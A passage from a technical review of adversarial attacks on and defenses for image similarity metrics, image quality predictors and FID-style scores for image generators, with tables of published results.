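|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| ℓ2 3 | 66.7 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 65.7 | 65.6 |

*NIGHTS accuracy in %, from Croce and colleagues.*

Ten times as many steps as in the main test lower accuracy by at most half a point.

Last, they tried Square Attack, which changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so misleading gradients don't affect it. After 5,000 queries per image, it had reversed none of the rankings that survived APGD.

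These encoders are also easier to test than E-LPIPS because they contain no randomness and their gradients are exact. The similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the loss can't flatten and leave the attacker with a near-zero gradient, as it can with a very confident classifier.

The checks make a large hidden weakness unlikely, but unlike LipSim, they don't prove a bound. The longer runs and Square Attack covered one encoder without tuning, and the main results come from a single APGD run per image. More starting points, or attacks transferred from another robust encoder, might lower the figures somewhat, but only a much larger drop would remove the advantage over earlier metrics on NIGHTS.

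### Seeing what a distance treats as similar

The attacks above make small changes to a picture. Feature inversion searches much more widely, for any image whose embedding matches that of a given picture *x*:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{z}\;\cos\big(\phi(z),\phi(x)\big)$$

Croce and colleagues searched for an image whose embedding matches that of a given picture. The picture itself is one solution, but the search uses only its embedding. They started from a gray image with faint noise and ran APGD for 500 steps with an ℓ2 budget of 100. Spread evenly, this budget would change each value by about 66 gray levels, which is enough to form a new picture.

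With the original CLIP, the search produces an image that looks like noise, yet its embedding is almost identical to the photograph's. This is an extreme violation of Kettunen and colleagues' first condition, that a distance should be large when people see a large difference. With the robust CLIP encoders, the search recovers recognizable subjects, colors and layout, and sometimes even small lettering, from an embedding of only 640 numbers. With the robust DINO, it also recovers the main features but often adds a pattern of square patches, probably because the transformer divides its input into such patches.

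To measure this, the team reconstructed 100 photographs with each encoder and had all the encoders compare the results with the originals.

| Reconstruction made with | Judged by CLIP | Judged by FARE CLIP | Judged by DINO | Judged by FARE DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| FARE CLIP | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| DINO | 0.26 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| FARE DINO | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

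*Average cosine similarity to the original photograph, from Croce and colleagues.*

The numbers are comparable only within a column, because the typical similarity between unrelated pictures may differ between encoders. The noise image made with CLIP has a CLIP similarity of 0.99, while the recognizable FARE reconstruction has 0.70, though a person would rank the FARE reconstruction higher. With DINO, which was not used to make either image, the similarity is 0.07 for the noise and 0.43 for the FARE reconstruction.

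Testing images on other networks is a reasonable substitute for testing them on people. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* tested people on images made to match a network's internal responses. People typically couldn't recognize images matched to a late stage of a standard network. How well other networks recognized an image closely predicted how well people did.

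Inversion also shows which image changes have little effect on a robust distance. The search with the FARE encoder sometimes returned a shifted or mirrored version of the photograph when it started from different noise. The distance between a picture and its mirror image must therefore be small. This is useful for finding copies, since flipping a picture is an easy way to disguise it, but it would be a fault in a metric for 3D reconstruction, where a mirrored view is wrong.

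A recognizable reconstruction doesn't guarantee robustness, as the "ensemble everything everywhere" classifier showed. For the robust CLIP encoders, though, the results of direct attacks and the inversions both suggest robustness.

Because CLIP also embeds text, the same search can start from a caption. Searching with the robust encoders produces recognizable versions of famous paintings and people that CLIP learned during training, while searching with the original CLIP again produces mostly noise.

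### Newer encoders and training methods

*LORE* (2025), a later attempt to improve on FARE, reports more stable training and higher clean accuracy than FARE on both CLIP and DINOv2, DINO's successor. It also finds that DINOv2 can become much more robust than CLIP with the same data and budget. That advantage doesn't carry over to similarity judgments in the tests by Croce and colleagues. Their FARE version of DINOv2 scores 88.4% on NIGHTS without an attack and 70.3% under the ℓ∞ attack, slightly below FARE CLIP with a similar transformer (90.6% and 71.5%). A better training method for classification may therefore need its own 2AFC test before anyone uses it for a perceptual distance.

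Robustness to small perturbations also doesn't imply robustness to ordinary variation. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested frozen encoders on naturally difficult images and found that robust CLIP often did worse than standard CLIP. SigLIP2, a newer encoder that also links images and text, did consistently better. SigLIP2 and *DINOv3* (2025) are obvious candidates for adversarial fine-tuning, and FARE could be applied to either, since it needs only the image encoder.

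DreamSim is also no longer the most accurate choice on every set of clean images. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* compares metrics with human judgments of edited, composited and 3D-rendered images. In that comparison, the vision-language model GPT-5.4 agreed with people 77.9% of the time and DreamSim 72.9%. A vision-language model can explain its choice and follow instructions about what to compare, but it still processes the image through an encoder, and the LLaVA results show that an attack on the encoder can ruin the answer.

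## Robust models that predict image quality scores

A perceptual distance measures how different two images look, while a quality predictor estimates the score people would give an image, such as 72 out of 100. Researchers train quality predictors on mean opinion scores, which average many people's ratings of the same picture. A full-reference predictor receives both the distorted image and the original, while a no-reference predictor receives only the image it scores, so it also works on photographs that have no perfect original.

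Similarity metrics and quality predictors overlap, because researchers often use LPIPS and DISTS as full-reference quality predictors and check whether their distances rank distorted images in the same order as people's ratings. But a distance doesn't show which of two images is better. A sharpened photograph and a blurred one can be equally far from the original, though people may clearly prefer the sharpened one.

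An attacker usually wants to raise a picture's score without improving the picture. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons for doing this. Developers can inflate their results in public benchmarks, and Microsoft's Bing has used quality predictors to rank image search results. The video encoder libaom has an option that sharpens video to raise its score on VMAF, a common quality predictor. An attacker may also want to lower the score of someone else's picture without visibly damaging it.

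### Measuring the damage

The usual measure of agreement with people is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the predictor puts images in the same order as the ratings, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. For *n* images without ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where *r* is the difference between an image's two ranks. Suppose a predictor ranks five images perfectly, and an attack then lifts the worst one to first place. That image moves by four ranks and the others by one each, so the squares add up to 16 + 4 = 20, and the correlation falls from 1 to 1 − 120/120 = 0.

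An attack that raises every score by the same amount, say 20 points, leaves rank correlation unchanged because the images stay in the same order. But someone who applies it only to their own image gains 20 points on everyone else. Studies therefore also report the change in score as a share of the predictor's range. In the 2024 benchmark, which ran 14 attacks on seven no-reference predictors, the average change was 60% of the range, and the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.748 to 0.453.

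Some papers calculate the correlation between a predictor's scores before and after an attack. This measures stability but not accuracy, since a predictor whose original scores were wrong can still have a correlation of 1.

*Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023) found that all 15 predictors it tested were susceptible to attack, though some much less so than others. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows that small perturbations can also inflate the scores that newer scorers, vision-language models, give to images.

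### Attacks without access to the model

An attacker who sees only a model's scores can still make them unreliable. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) describes an attack that uses up to 10,000 queries per image. On LIVE, a standard set of rated images, it lowered the rank correlation between the ratings and the scores of a predictor called UNIQUE from 0.97 to 0.01. On two other datasets, the correlations for UNIQUE and another predictor, TReS, became negative (−0.23 to −0.41), so both tended to give higher scores to worse images.

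*SEGA* avoids most of these queries by building the perturbation on other predictors. A network's gradient contains much fine detail that other networks don't share, so SEGA averages gradients over three source models and ten slightly noisy copies of the image. In a test on the predictor DBCNN, the correlation between scores before and after the attack was 0.84 with one source model and no noisy copies. Adding source models lowered it to 0.79, adding noisy copies lowered it to 0.67, and doing both lowered it to 0.57.

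SEGA takes 1.3 seconds per image, compared with about 30 for the query attack. In a direct comparison on DBCNN, SEGA disrupted the ranking more (0.56 against 0.68), but the query attack changed scores by an average of 41 points out of 100, compared with 10 for SEGA.

### Penalizing steep gradients

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on No-Reference Image Quality Models*, start from the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the largest possible change in the score *f* is approximately

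$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\approx\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_1,$$

where the norm on the right is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Their training penalizes this sum. Calculating the penalty exactly would require differentiating the network twice, so they estimate it by taking a small step of size *h* in the direction of the gradient's sign and dividing the change in score by *h*. If a step of 0.01 raises the score from 60 to 63, the estimate is 300, and an attack with ε = 4/255 on a 0–1 pixel scale should move the score by about 4.7 points.

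Rank correlation on unaltered images fell by 0.005 to 0.040 across the four predictors that Liu and colleagues tested. The penalty reduces the score's slope only near each training image, so a multi-step attack may still reach steeper slopes farther away.

### Which score should an attacked image have?

Adversarial training is harder for quality predictors than for classifiers. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after an attack, but its quality may have dropped. The viewing test by Laidlaw and colleagues showed that people notice some of these attacks. Training a predictor to give such images their original ratings teaches it to ignore visible noise.

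One solution is to lower the rating according to how much the image has changed, as measured by SSIM or LPIPS. The size of this reduction has to match each dataset's rating scale, and the metric that determines it may itself be easy to fool. The 2024 benchmark tested both metrics on two predictors. Reductions based on SSIM preserved more of the correlation under attack than those based on LPIPS, and the most robust models were trained with the smallest perturbation budget, 2/255.

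### BiRQA: clean images as anchors

Gushchin and colleagues proposed another solution in 2026, a full-reference predictor called BiRQA (Bidirectional Robust Quality Assessment). It first turns the two images into four maps, which show SSIM, local detail, color differences and local binary patterns (whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbors). A small network processes the maps at four sizes and passes information from fine to coarse scales and back. For each image, the network also calculates how much weight each scale has in the final score.

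BiRQA has 5.5 million parameters and processes about 15 full-HD images per second on a data-center graphics card, roughly three times the speed of TOPIQ, a strong earlier predictor.

Its robust version uses anchored adversarial training. In each batch of 16 images, eight stay clean and serve as anchors, and PGD attacks the other eight. The training loss penalizes an attacked image if its score falls outside the range between the model's scores for the two anchors with the closest human ratings. For example, if an attacked image has a human rating of 6.0 and the model scores its neighboring anchors 5.8 and 6.2, any score between those two adds no penalty, while a score of 7.0 is a violation of 0.8. The loss averages the four largest violations in the batch, scaled by the batch's range of ratings, and training combines it with an ordinary prediction loss.

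Gushchin and colleagues prove that the largest error in a batch is at most the sum of the largest error on an anchor, the largest gap in rating between an attacked image and its neighboring anchors, and the largest violation. If these are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, no score in the batch is wrong by more than 0.6. The bound is useful for monitoring training, but it gives no guarantee for a new image, because the image's rating is unknown and the attack on it may be stronger.

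The anchors also solve less of the rating problem than they seem to. Each batch covers only a twentieth of the rating scale, so eight evenly spaced anchors are about 0.7 points apart on a 100-point scale. The attacked image therefore has to keep almost exactly its original score, even if the attack makes it look slightly worse.

The same paper applies several kinds of adversarial training to LPIPS, TOPIQ and BiRQA. The table shows rank correlation on KADID-10k, a set of 10,125 rated distorted images, and 2AFC accuracy on BAPPS. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that includes APGD, and its budget here is 8/255.

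| Model | Adversarial training | KADID-10k, no attack | KADID-10k, AutoAttack | BAPPS, no attack, % | BAPPS, AutoAttack, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | None | 0.893 | 0.239 | 74.2 | 13.5 |
| | Plain (R-LPIPS) | 0.858 | 0.266 | 72.8 | 29.8 |
| | Adjusted ratings | 0.852 | 0.481 | 72.9 | 41.2 |
| | Anchored | 0.860 | 0.532 | 73.6 | 45.9 |
| BiRQA | None | 0.954 | 0.350 | 79.4 | 37.6 |
| | Plain | 0.902 | 0.357 | 77.1 | 41.7 |
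| | Adjusted ratings | 0.907 | 0.560 | 77.1 | 48.5 |
| | Anchored | 0.941 | 0.597 | 78.2 | 58.0 |

*Figures from Gushchin and colleagues (2026).*

On KADID-10k, plain adversarial training barely helps, and most of the improvement comes from adjusting the ratings. Anchors add a little more robustness, and BiRQA also keeps more of its accuracy on clean images. It is puzzling that plain training does so poorly, because anchored training uses nearly the same target scores. Keeping half of each batch clean may explain part of the difference.

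The table also includes standard LPIPS, which the 2025 retest of R-LPIPS left out. Plain adversarial training raises LPIPS's accuracy on BAPPS under AutoAttack from 13.5% to 29.8%, which is still well below the 50% that guessing would give.

BiRQA may be less robust than its results suggest. Local binary patterns depend on yes-or-no comparisons between pixels, which have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack may miss changes that would fool the metric. A single gradient step (FGSM) leaves the version without adversarial training at 40.5% on BAPPS, and AutoAttack lowers this only to 37.6%. For LPIPS, the drop is from 26.0% to 13.5%. However, two gradient-free attacks did less damage to BiRQA than most of the gradient attacks, which suggests that its gradients are at least partly useful to an attacker. Replacing the comparisons with a smooth approximation during the attack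 would be a better test.

Anchored training makes scoring no slower, but it raised BiRQA's training time from 105 to 259 minutes.

### Cleaning the image before scoring

Another defense is to process the image before the predictor scores it, to try to remove the perturbation. This leaves the predictor unchanged, but it can remove or add defects the predictor is supposed to measure. Blurring, for example, hides noise and makes a sharp photograph look worse.

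The 2024 benchmark tested 17 such methods on no-reference predictors. In the table, an unaware attack targets the predictor alone, while an aware attack also uses the gradients of the cleaning step.

| Cleaning step | Correlation, no attack | Correlation, unaware attack | Correlation, aware attack | Score change, aware attack, % of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 0.453 | – | – |
| Mirror the image | 0.768 | 0.710 | 0.356 | 88 |
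| JPEG (differentiable version) | 0.729 | 0.703 | 0.651 | 32 |
| Add random noise | 0.707 | 0.693 | 0.567 | 56 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.569 | 0.347 | 0.278 | 49 |
| Diffusion model (DiffPure) | 0.566 | 0.549 | 0.466 | 28 |

*Figures from Gushchin and colleagues (2024).*

Mirroring works surprisingly well against an unaware attack and adds almost no overhead. It can't stop an attacker who knows about it, because they can attack the mirrored image and then mirror it back. Its result under the aware attack, 0.356, is therefore a reasonable estimate of an undefended predictor's result in that test. Compared with that estimate, JPEG compression helps a lot. DiffPure limits the change in score slightly better, but it takes 2.6 seconds per image and loses a quarter of the correlation even without an attack.

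In the BiRQA paper, applying DiffPure to the model without adversarial training raised its accuracy on BAPPS under AutoAttack from 37.6% to 45.2%, a smaller gain than anchored training gave. DiffPure beat anchored training only against Square Attack (71.2% against 69.0%), whose large colored blocks look least like the perturbations used in training.

### Changing the architecture

*Robustness as Architecture* (Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2025) adds a block to an existing no-reference predictor instead of training the predictor on attacks. The block shrinks the feature maps to a square, halves the number of channels, and applies an orthogonal convolution in the frequency domain. An orthogonal operation preserves length, as a rotation does when it turns (3, 4) into (−4, 3), so this convolution does not enlarge a perturbation. The team then removes 10% of the network's weights and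 retrains the network for five epochs.

LipSim limits every layer in this way, but here the limit applies to only one. If the earlier layers make a perturbation 50 times larger, the orthogonal convolution passes it on at that size, so the network has no overall bound. Some of the benefit could also come from the smaller feature maps or the retraining.

Meleshin and colleagues compared their method with the gradient penalty and with adversarial training that adjusts the ratings. They raised the PGD budget from 2/255 to 10/255 and measured the area under the score gain curve, where lower is better.

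| Predictor | Defense | Correlation, no attack | Score gain, 1 PGD step | Score gain, 8 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | None | 0.926 | 0.409 | 1.821 |
| | Gradient penalty | 0.904 | 0.305 | 1.479 |
| | Adversarial training | 0.855 | 0.365 | 1.373 |
| | New architecture | 0.921 | 0.261 | 1.481 |
| KonCept | None | 0.915 | 0.359 | 1.190 |
| | Gradient penalty | 0.794 | 0.122 | 0.250 |
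| | Adversarial training | 0.815 | 0.062 | 0.078 |
| | New architecture | 0.884 | 0.244 | 0.534 |
| TReS | None | 0.918 | 0.300 | 1.086 |
| | Gradient penalty | 0.887 | 0.307 | 0.748 |
| | Adversarial training | 0.886 | 0.357 | 1.085 |
| | New architecture | 0.919 | 0.314 | 1.084 |

*Figures from Meleshin and colleagues.*

The new architecture keeps the most accuracy on clean images, but its protection varies by model. On KonCept it halves the score gain from eight PGD steps, while adversarial training removes more than 90% of it. On TReS it does not change the gain from PGD. The paper reports different results for the adversarially trained Linearity model under one-step PGD, 0.365 in this comparison and −0.209 in another, so this baseline is uncertain.

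The block's effect depends on its position. At the start of Linearity, it lowered the correlation to 0.766 and gave no protection, probably because it disrupted the features that all later layers use. Near the end, it kept the correlation at 0.923, but scoring the test set took nearly three times as long, before any weights were removed.

### FS-IQA: adding noise to features

Randomized smoothing can provide a robustness certificate for a quality predictor, but adding noise to the image degrades the quality being measured. Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025), in *FS-IQA*, add the noise to the network's features instead. They freeze the main network and train a small module that reduces its output to 512 numbers between 0 and 1. They then make 2,000 noisy copies of these numbers, score each copy with a small network, and take the median score.

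The main network runs only once, so a score without a certificate takes 33 to 40 milliseconds. Methods that add noise to the image and then remove it need 7 to 10 seconds.

The certificate has two parts. The first guarantees that the median stays between roughly the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy scores if the features change by no more than σ, the standard deviation of the noise. For example, if those percentiles are 55 and 66, the score must stay in that range.

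The second part converts the limit on features into a limit on pixels:

$$\varepsilon_x=\frac{\sigma}{\|J(x)\|_2}.$$

*J* is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, and its norm is the largest factor by which a tiny perturbation can grow. With σ = 0.25 and a factor of 5, the certified radius is 0.05.

This conversion is only approximate, because the factor can change as the image changes. For example, the function *x*² has a slope of 0.2 at *x* = 0.1. With σ = 0.1, the formula gives a radius of 0.5, but moving from 0.1 to 0.6 changes the output by 0.35, more than three times the limit of 0.1. The FS-IQA certificate is therefore weaker than LipSim's, which holds at any distance. The method gives no certificate when the factor is close to zero, where the formula would produce a huge radius. This happened for 1.5% of images.

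Shumitskaya and colleagues compared FS-IQA with five methods that add noise to the image. On KADID-10k, they averaged the results for LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim:

| Method | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the image, median score | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Noise on the image, then a denoiser trained for quality prediction | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| FS-IQA | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

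*Rank correlation with human ratings, from Shumitskaya and colleagues.*

FS-IQA clearly preserves accuracy, but the columns don't represent equal levels of protection. A σ of 0.5 is very large for pixels between 0 and 1 but may be mild for features, and it gives a different certified radius in each case. A fairer comparison would fix the radius and the width of the guaranteed score range, then compare the correlations.

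Shumitskaya and colleagues also attacked KonCept with perturbations far beyond the certified radius, using ten gradient steps on 100 images. The undefended model's scores rose by up to 60%, while FS-IQA's scores fell. The researchers see the drop as agreement with human judgment, since the images did get worse. But the attack was meant to raise the scores, and leaving the images unchanged would have kept them higher, so it evidently failed to find a direction that raises them. A stronger attack might still raise FS-IQA's scores.

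### Do these defenses work for distances?

The BiRQA paper provides the most direct evidence that anchored training also works for an LPIPS-type distance. It runs the same attacks on LPIPS and two quality predictors, and anchored training improved all three. However, the method needs a rating for each training image, and datasets such as NIGHTS only record which of two images people chose.

FS-IQA also works with LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim, but it replaces their distance formulas with a scoring network trained on ratings. Its certificate applies to that new predictor and assumes the attacker alters only the distorted image. In copy search, where the two images may show different scenes, a network trained to compare pictures with their distorted versions may give meaningless scores. BiRQA has the same problem.

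The evidence for the gradient penalty and the orthogonal block comes only from no-reference predictors. To protect a distance metric, training would have to apply the penalty to slightly altered copies of the reference image, because the gradient at an exact copy is already zero.

BiRQA and the robust CLIP distances were tested against different attacks, so their scores on BAPPS are not directly comparable. BiRQA scored 58.0%, and the best CLIP distance scored 30.2%. BiRQA's attack budget was twice as large, but Croce and colleagues tested the CLIP distances with enlarged patches and altered reference images, which makes their test harder.

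## What attackable metrics mean for scoring image generators

A generated image has no original to compare it with, so researchers usually score a generator by comparing a large set of its images with a large set of real ones. The standard score is FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), introduced in 2017, and a lower FID is better. FID uses features from Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so it can fail in the same ways as a perceptual distance built on such a network.

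### How FID works

The encoder turns each image into 2,048 numbers. For the real images, FID takes the average of these feature vectors, μ_r, and their covariance matrix, Σ_r, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. It does the same for the generated images and combines the results:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

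Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real images have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated images have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. The second term penalizes a generator whose images are too similar to each other, even if each one looks good.

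Researchers normally use 50,000 generated images to compute FID, because estimating a 2,048 × 2,048 covariance matrix takes far more than 2,048 images. FID depends only on the averages and covariances of the image features, so two sets of images that agree on both have an FID of zero, whatever the images look like.

### Good images with bad scores, and the reverse

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, attacked FID in both directions. To raise it, they used 100 steps of PGD on each ImageNet photograph to move its features as far as possible. With changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value, or 2.6 gray levels if values run from 0 to 1, the FID between ImageNet and its altered copy rose from 0 to 7,929. The attack handles each image separately and doesn't optimize FID itself, so a better attack could probably raise FID further.

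They then started from random noise and adjusted it until its features matched those of a real photograph. The resulting images still looked like noise, but their FID to ImageNet was 1.05. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured an FID of 1.68 for real photographs from ImageNet's validation set against its training set. The noise had an advantage because each noise image copied the features of a photograph in the reference set. Even so, an FID score, however low, does not guarantee that the images show anything.

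Alfarra and colleagues' remedy, R-FID, keeps the FID formula but replaces Inception with an adversarially trained version. They trained two such versions, with ℓ2 budgets κ of 64 and 128, presumably for pixel values from 0 to 255. With the κ = 128 version, the score of the altered photographs fell from 7,929 to 4.5, and images optimized from noise scored 340.

The two encoders have different scales, so 4.5 means little without other R-FID values beside it:

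| Images compared with ImageNet | R-FID (κ = 128) |
|---|---|
| Attack, up to 0.01 per value | 4.5 |
| Gaussian blur, strength 1 | 15.5 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 16.7 |
| Attack, up to 0.02 | 92.1 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.4 | 198.3 |
| Attack, up to 0.03 | 264.6 |
| Images optimized from noise | 340 |
| Attack, up to 0.04 | 503.6 |

*Figures from Alfarra and colleagues.*

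R-FID raises the budget an attacker needs, but not by much. At a budget of 0.01, an attack changes the score less than a mild blur does, as it should. At 0.03, or 7.7 gray levels, it changes the score more than random noise with a standard deviation of about 100 gray levels, which ruins a photograph. At 0.04, altered photographs score worse than images that began as noise.

### R-FID as a judge of generators

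A score that resists attacks could still be a poor measure of ordinary generators. Alfarra and colleagues tested R-FID on faces generated by StyleGAN2, using its FFHQ training photographs as the reference. The FID was 2.65, and the R-FID with κ = 128 was 113.8. Two separate halves of the real photographs had an R-FID of only 0.006, so the robust encoder clearly separates generated faces from real ones.

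Alfarra and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it could be one if the encoder picks up flaws that Inception misses. But StyleGAN2's faces look convincing, and their R-FID of 113.8 is higher than that of heavily blurred ImageNet photographs (89.1). The encoder may be reacting to something people barely notice, and the study included no human judgments.

A second test used truncation, which moves StyleGAN2's internal code for each image towards the average code. With α = 0.7, the code moves 30% of the way, and with α = 1.0 it doesn't move. Truncated faces have fewer artifacts but are less varied. Their FID is much worse (about 21, against 2.65 without truncation), and Alfarra and colleagues consider this ranking a mistake. The truncated faces' R-FID is also worse, but by a smaller margin (119.9 against 113.8 with κ = 128, and 98.3 against 88.1 with κ = 64).

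Neither score is clearly wrong here. FID is supposed to penalize missing variety, and truncation removes variety. The truncated set would be better for someone who wants clean individual faces, but it might not be for someone who wants a faithful sample of human faces. Replacing the encoder can't settle which set is better, because the formula still combines quality and variety into one number.

Alfarra and colleagues also attacked the generator's input instead of the pixels, looking for input codes whose images have features far from those of real faces. Their text says that R-FID rose by 44% with κ = 64 and α = 0.7, while FID rose by 1,000% in the same setup. Their own figures don't match those labels:

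| Score | Truncation α | Before attack | After attack | Rise | Rise, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.7 | 21.33 | 34.10 | 12.8 | 60 |
| FID | 1.0 | 2.65 | 31.68 | 29.0 | 1,095 |
| R-FID, κ = 64 | 0.7 | 98.3 | 128.1 | 29.8 | 30 |
| R-FID, κ = 64 | 1.0 | 88.1 | 157.8 | 69.7 | 79 |
| R-FID, κ = 128 | 0.7 | 119.9 | 126.6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| R-FID, κ = 128 | 1.0 | 113.8 | 162.8 | 49.0 | 43 |

*Scores from Alfarra and colleagues; the rises follow from them.*

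Both percentages fit α = 1.0, and the 44% is closest to the κ = 128 version. R-FID rises by a much smaller percentage than FID, largely because it starts from a much higher value. In absolute terms, it rises more than FID in three of the four comparisons. Neither calculation is decisive when the scales differ.

A good score should also rise when images get worse, and the attacks on R-FID visibly damaged the faces, so a rise there isn't a failure. Better evidence against FID is that, after the attack, it gives similar values to the α = 0.7 faces, which still look good (34.10), and the α = 1.0 faces, which have obvious artifacts (31.68).

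### A lower score without better images

A generator's score can improve without its images getting better, even when no one is trying to cheat. Few researchers would add an adversarial perturbation to their generator's output, but ordinary choices in training or selection can exploit the same weaknesses in the metric.

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, showed how large these blind spots are without altering any pixels. They generated 250,000 images with StyleGAN2 and drew 50,000 of them, using sampling probabilities optimized to lower FID. FID fell from 5.30 to 1.78 on faces and from 12.96 to 3.59 on a dataset of places, a 72% drop in the latter case. The chosen images looked no better than the rest, although a real improvement of that size should be obvious. The same distance computed with CLIP features fell by only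 4% on faces and 11% on places.

The selection worked mainly by matching how often Inception assigns images to particular ImageNet classes. A single linear layer turns Inception's 2,048 features into class scores, and ImageNet has no class for people. On generated portraits, FID therefore responds most to regions outside the face, where Inception detects objects such as seat belts or bow ties. A generator can get a better score by producing seat belts as often as they appear in the real images, even if its faces are no better.

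A generator can accidentally improve its FID without improving its images when it learns from another ImageNet network. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator uses ImageNet features. The two had similar FIDs, but Projected FastGAN's faces were much more distorted, and its distance in CLIP features was clearly higher.

Generators can also differ in this way without any shared training. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) found that FID ranks the diffusion model DDPM above StyleSwin on celebrity faces, although StyleSwin's images look better. This is because DDPM's images happen to match the class frequencies of the real ones. The paper's own distance compares wavelet coefficients, which describe detail at several scales, and ranks StyleSwin first. It has no trained encoder, so it isn't biased toward particular classes.

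### Losses that share an encoder with the score

LPIPS is a common training loss, and its encoders learned from ImageNet, as FID's did. Consistency models, which generate an image in one step, originally used LPIPS to compare their outputs at neighboring noise levels. Song and Dhariwal (2023), in *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models*, removed it for two reasons. It could leak ImageNet features into the generator and make FID look better than it should, and it added the cost of running a second network. They replaced it with the Pseudo-Huber loss,

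$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\|x-y\|_2^2+c^2}-c,$$

which behaves like squared error for small differences and like ordinary distance for large ones, so outliers have less influence.

With this and several other changes, FID reached 2.51 on CIFAR-10 and 3.25 on small ImageNet images, respectively 3.5 and 4 times better than earlier consistency models trained without a diffusion model as teacher. A good FID evidently doesn't require LPIPS. Song and Dhariwal cite Kynkäänniemi and colleagues for the risk of bias, but that experiment used a different kind of training feedback. How much LPIPS had inflated the earlier scores remains unknown.

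*Directly Denoising Diffusion Models* (2024) returns to LPIPS and applies the Pseudo-Huber idea to it, using √(LPIPS + *c*²) − *c* as the loss, but still compares methods by FID. The formula reduces the influence of outliers, but it always increases with LPIPS, so it ranks image pairs in the same order as LPIPS and has the same blind spots.

A robust metric might be safer to use as a training loss. Kettunen and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training a network with 10 million parameters to remove noise from photographs, and to enlarge them fourfold, with either LPIPS or E-LPIPS as the loss. E-LPIPS gave consistently better results, but the average gains were small. The clearer benefit was stability, because training on LPIPS occasionally got stuck in odd solutions with some network designs, and they never saw this with E-LPIPS. Training with E-LPIPS took no longer than with LPIPS.

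The small gains make sense because a denoising network starts from a picture that already resembles the answer and has to work on many photographs. It can't easily find the patterns that an attack tailors to a single image. The occasional odd solutions suggest that training sometimes finds a blind spot in the metric anyway.

### Training on FID itself

Until recently, FID was hard to use as a training loss because it needs tens of thousands of images, while a training step handles about a thousand. Yang and colleagues solved this in April 2026 with FD-loss, which keeps running averages of the features' mean and covariance over many steps and calculates gradients only for the current batch. A one-step generator trained with this loss reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, less than half the 1.68 of real validation photographs.

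In pairwise comparisons, people still preferred real photographs to images from the best generator in the study. To measure the remaining gap, Yang and colleagues computed the same kind of distance with other encoders and divided each result by the distance for real validation photographs. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training set as real photographs are. The table shows the results of training a small generator, pMF-B, on different encoders. MAE is an encoder that learned to fill in missing parts of images.

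| Encoders in the training loss | FID | Ratio with CLIP | Average ratio, six encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Figures from Yang and colleagues.*

Training a generator on Inception cuts FID by three quarters but barely reduces the CLIP ratio. Training on SigLIP2 more than doubles FID, so anyone judging by FID alone would reject it. Yet Yang and colleagues found that generators trained on modern encoders produced objects with better structure than the generator with the lowest FID.

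None of these generators trained on CLIP, but CLIP is not fully independent of SigLIP2, since both learned to match images with text. The DINOv2 result is somewhat reassuring because DINOv2 learned without text. Its ratio falls from 10.13 for the original generator to 4.65 for the one trained on three encoders.

More aggressive training makes the problem visible. Yang and colleagues optimized Inception-based scores with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, and the Inception Score, an older measure that rewards confident and varied classifications, reached 660, versus 232 for real photographs. But the images had unnatural colors and clear artifacts, and the six-encoder average rose to 50.66.

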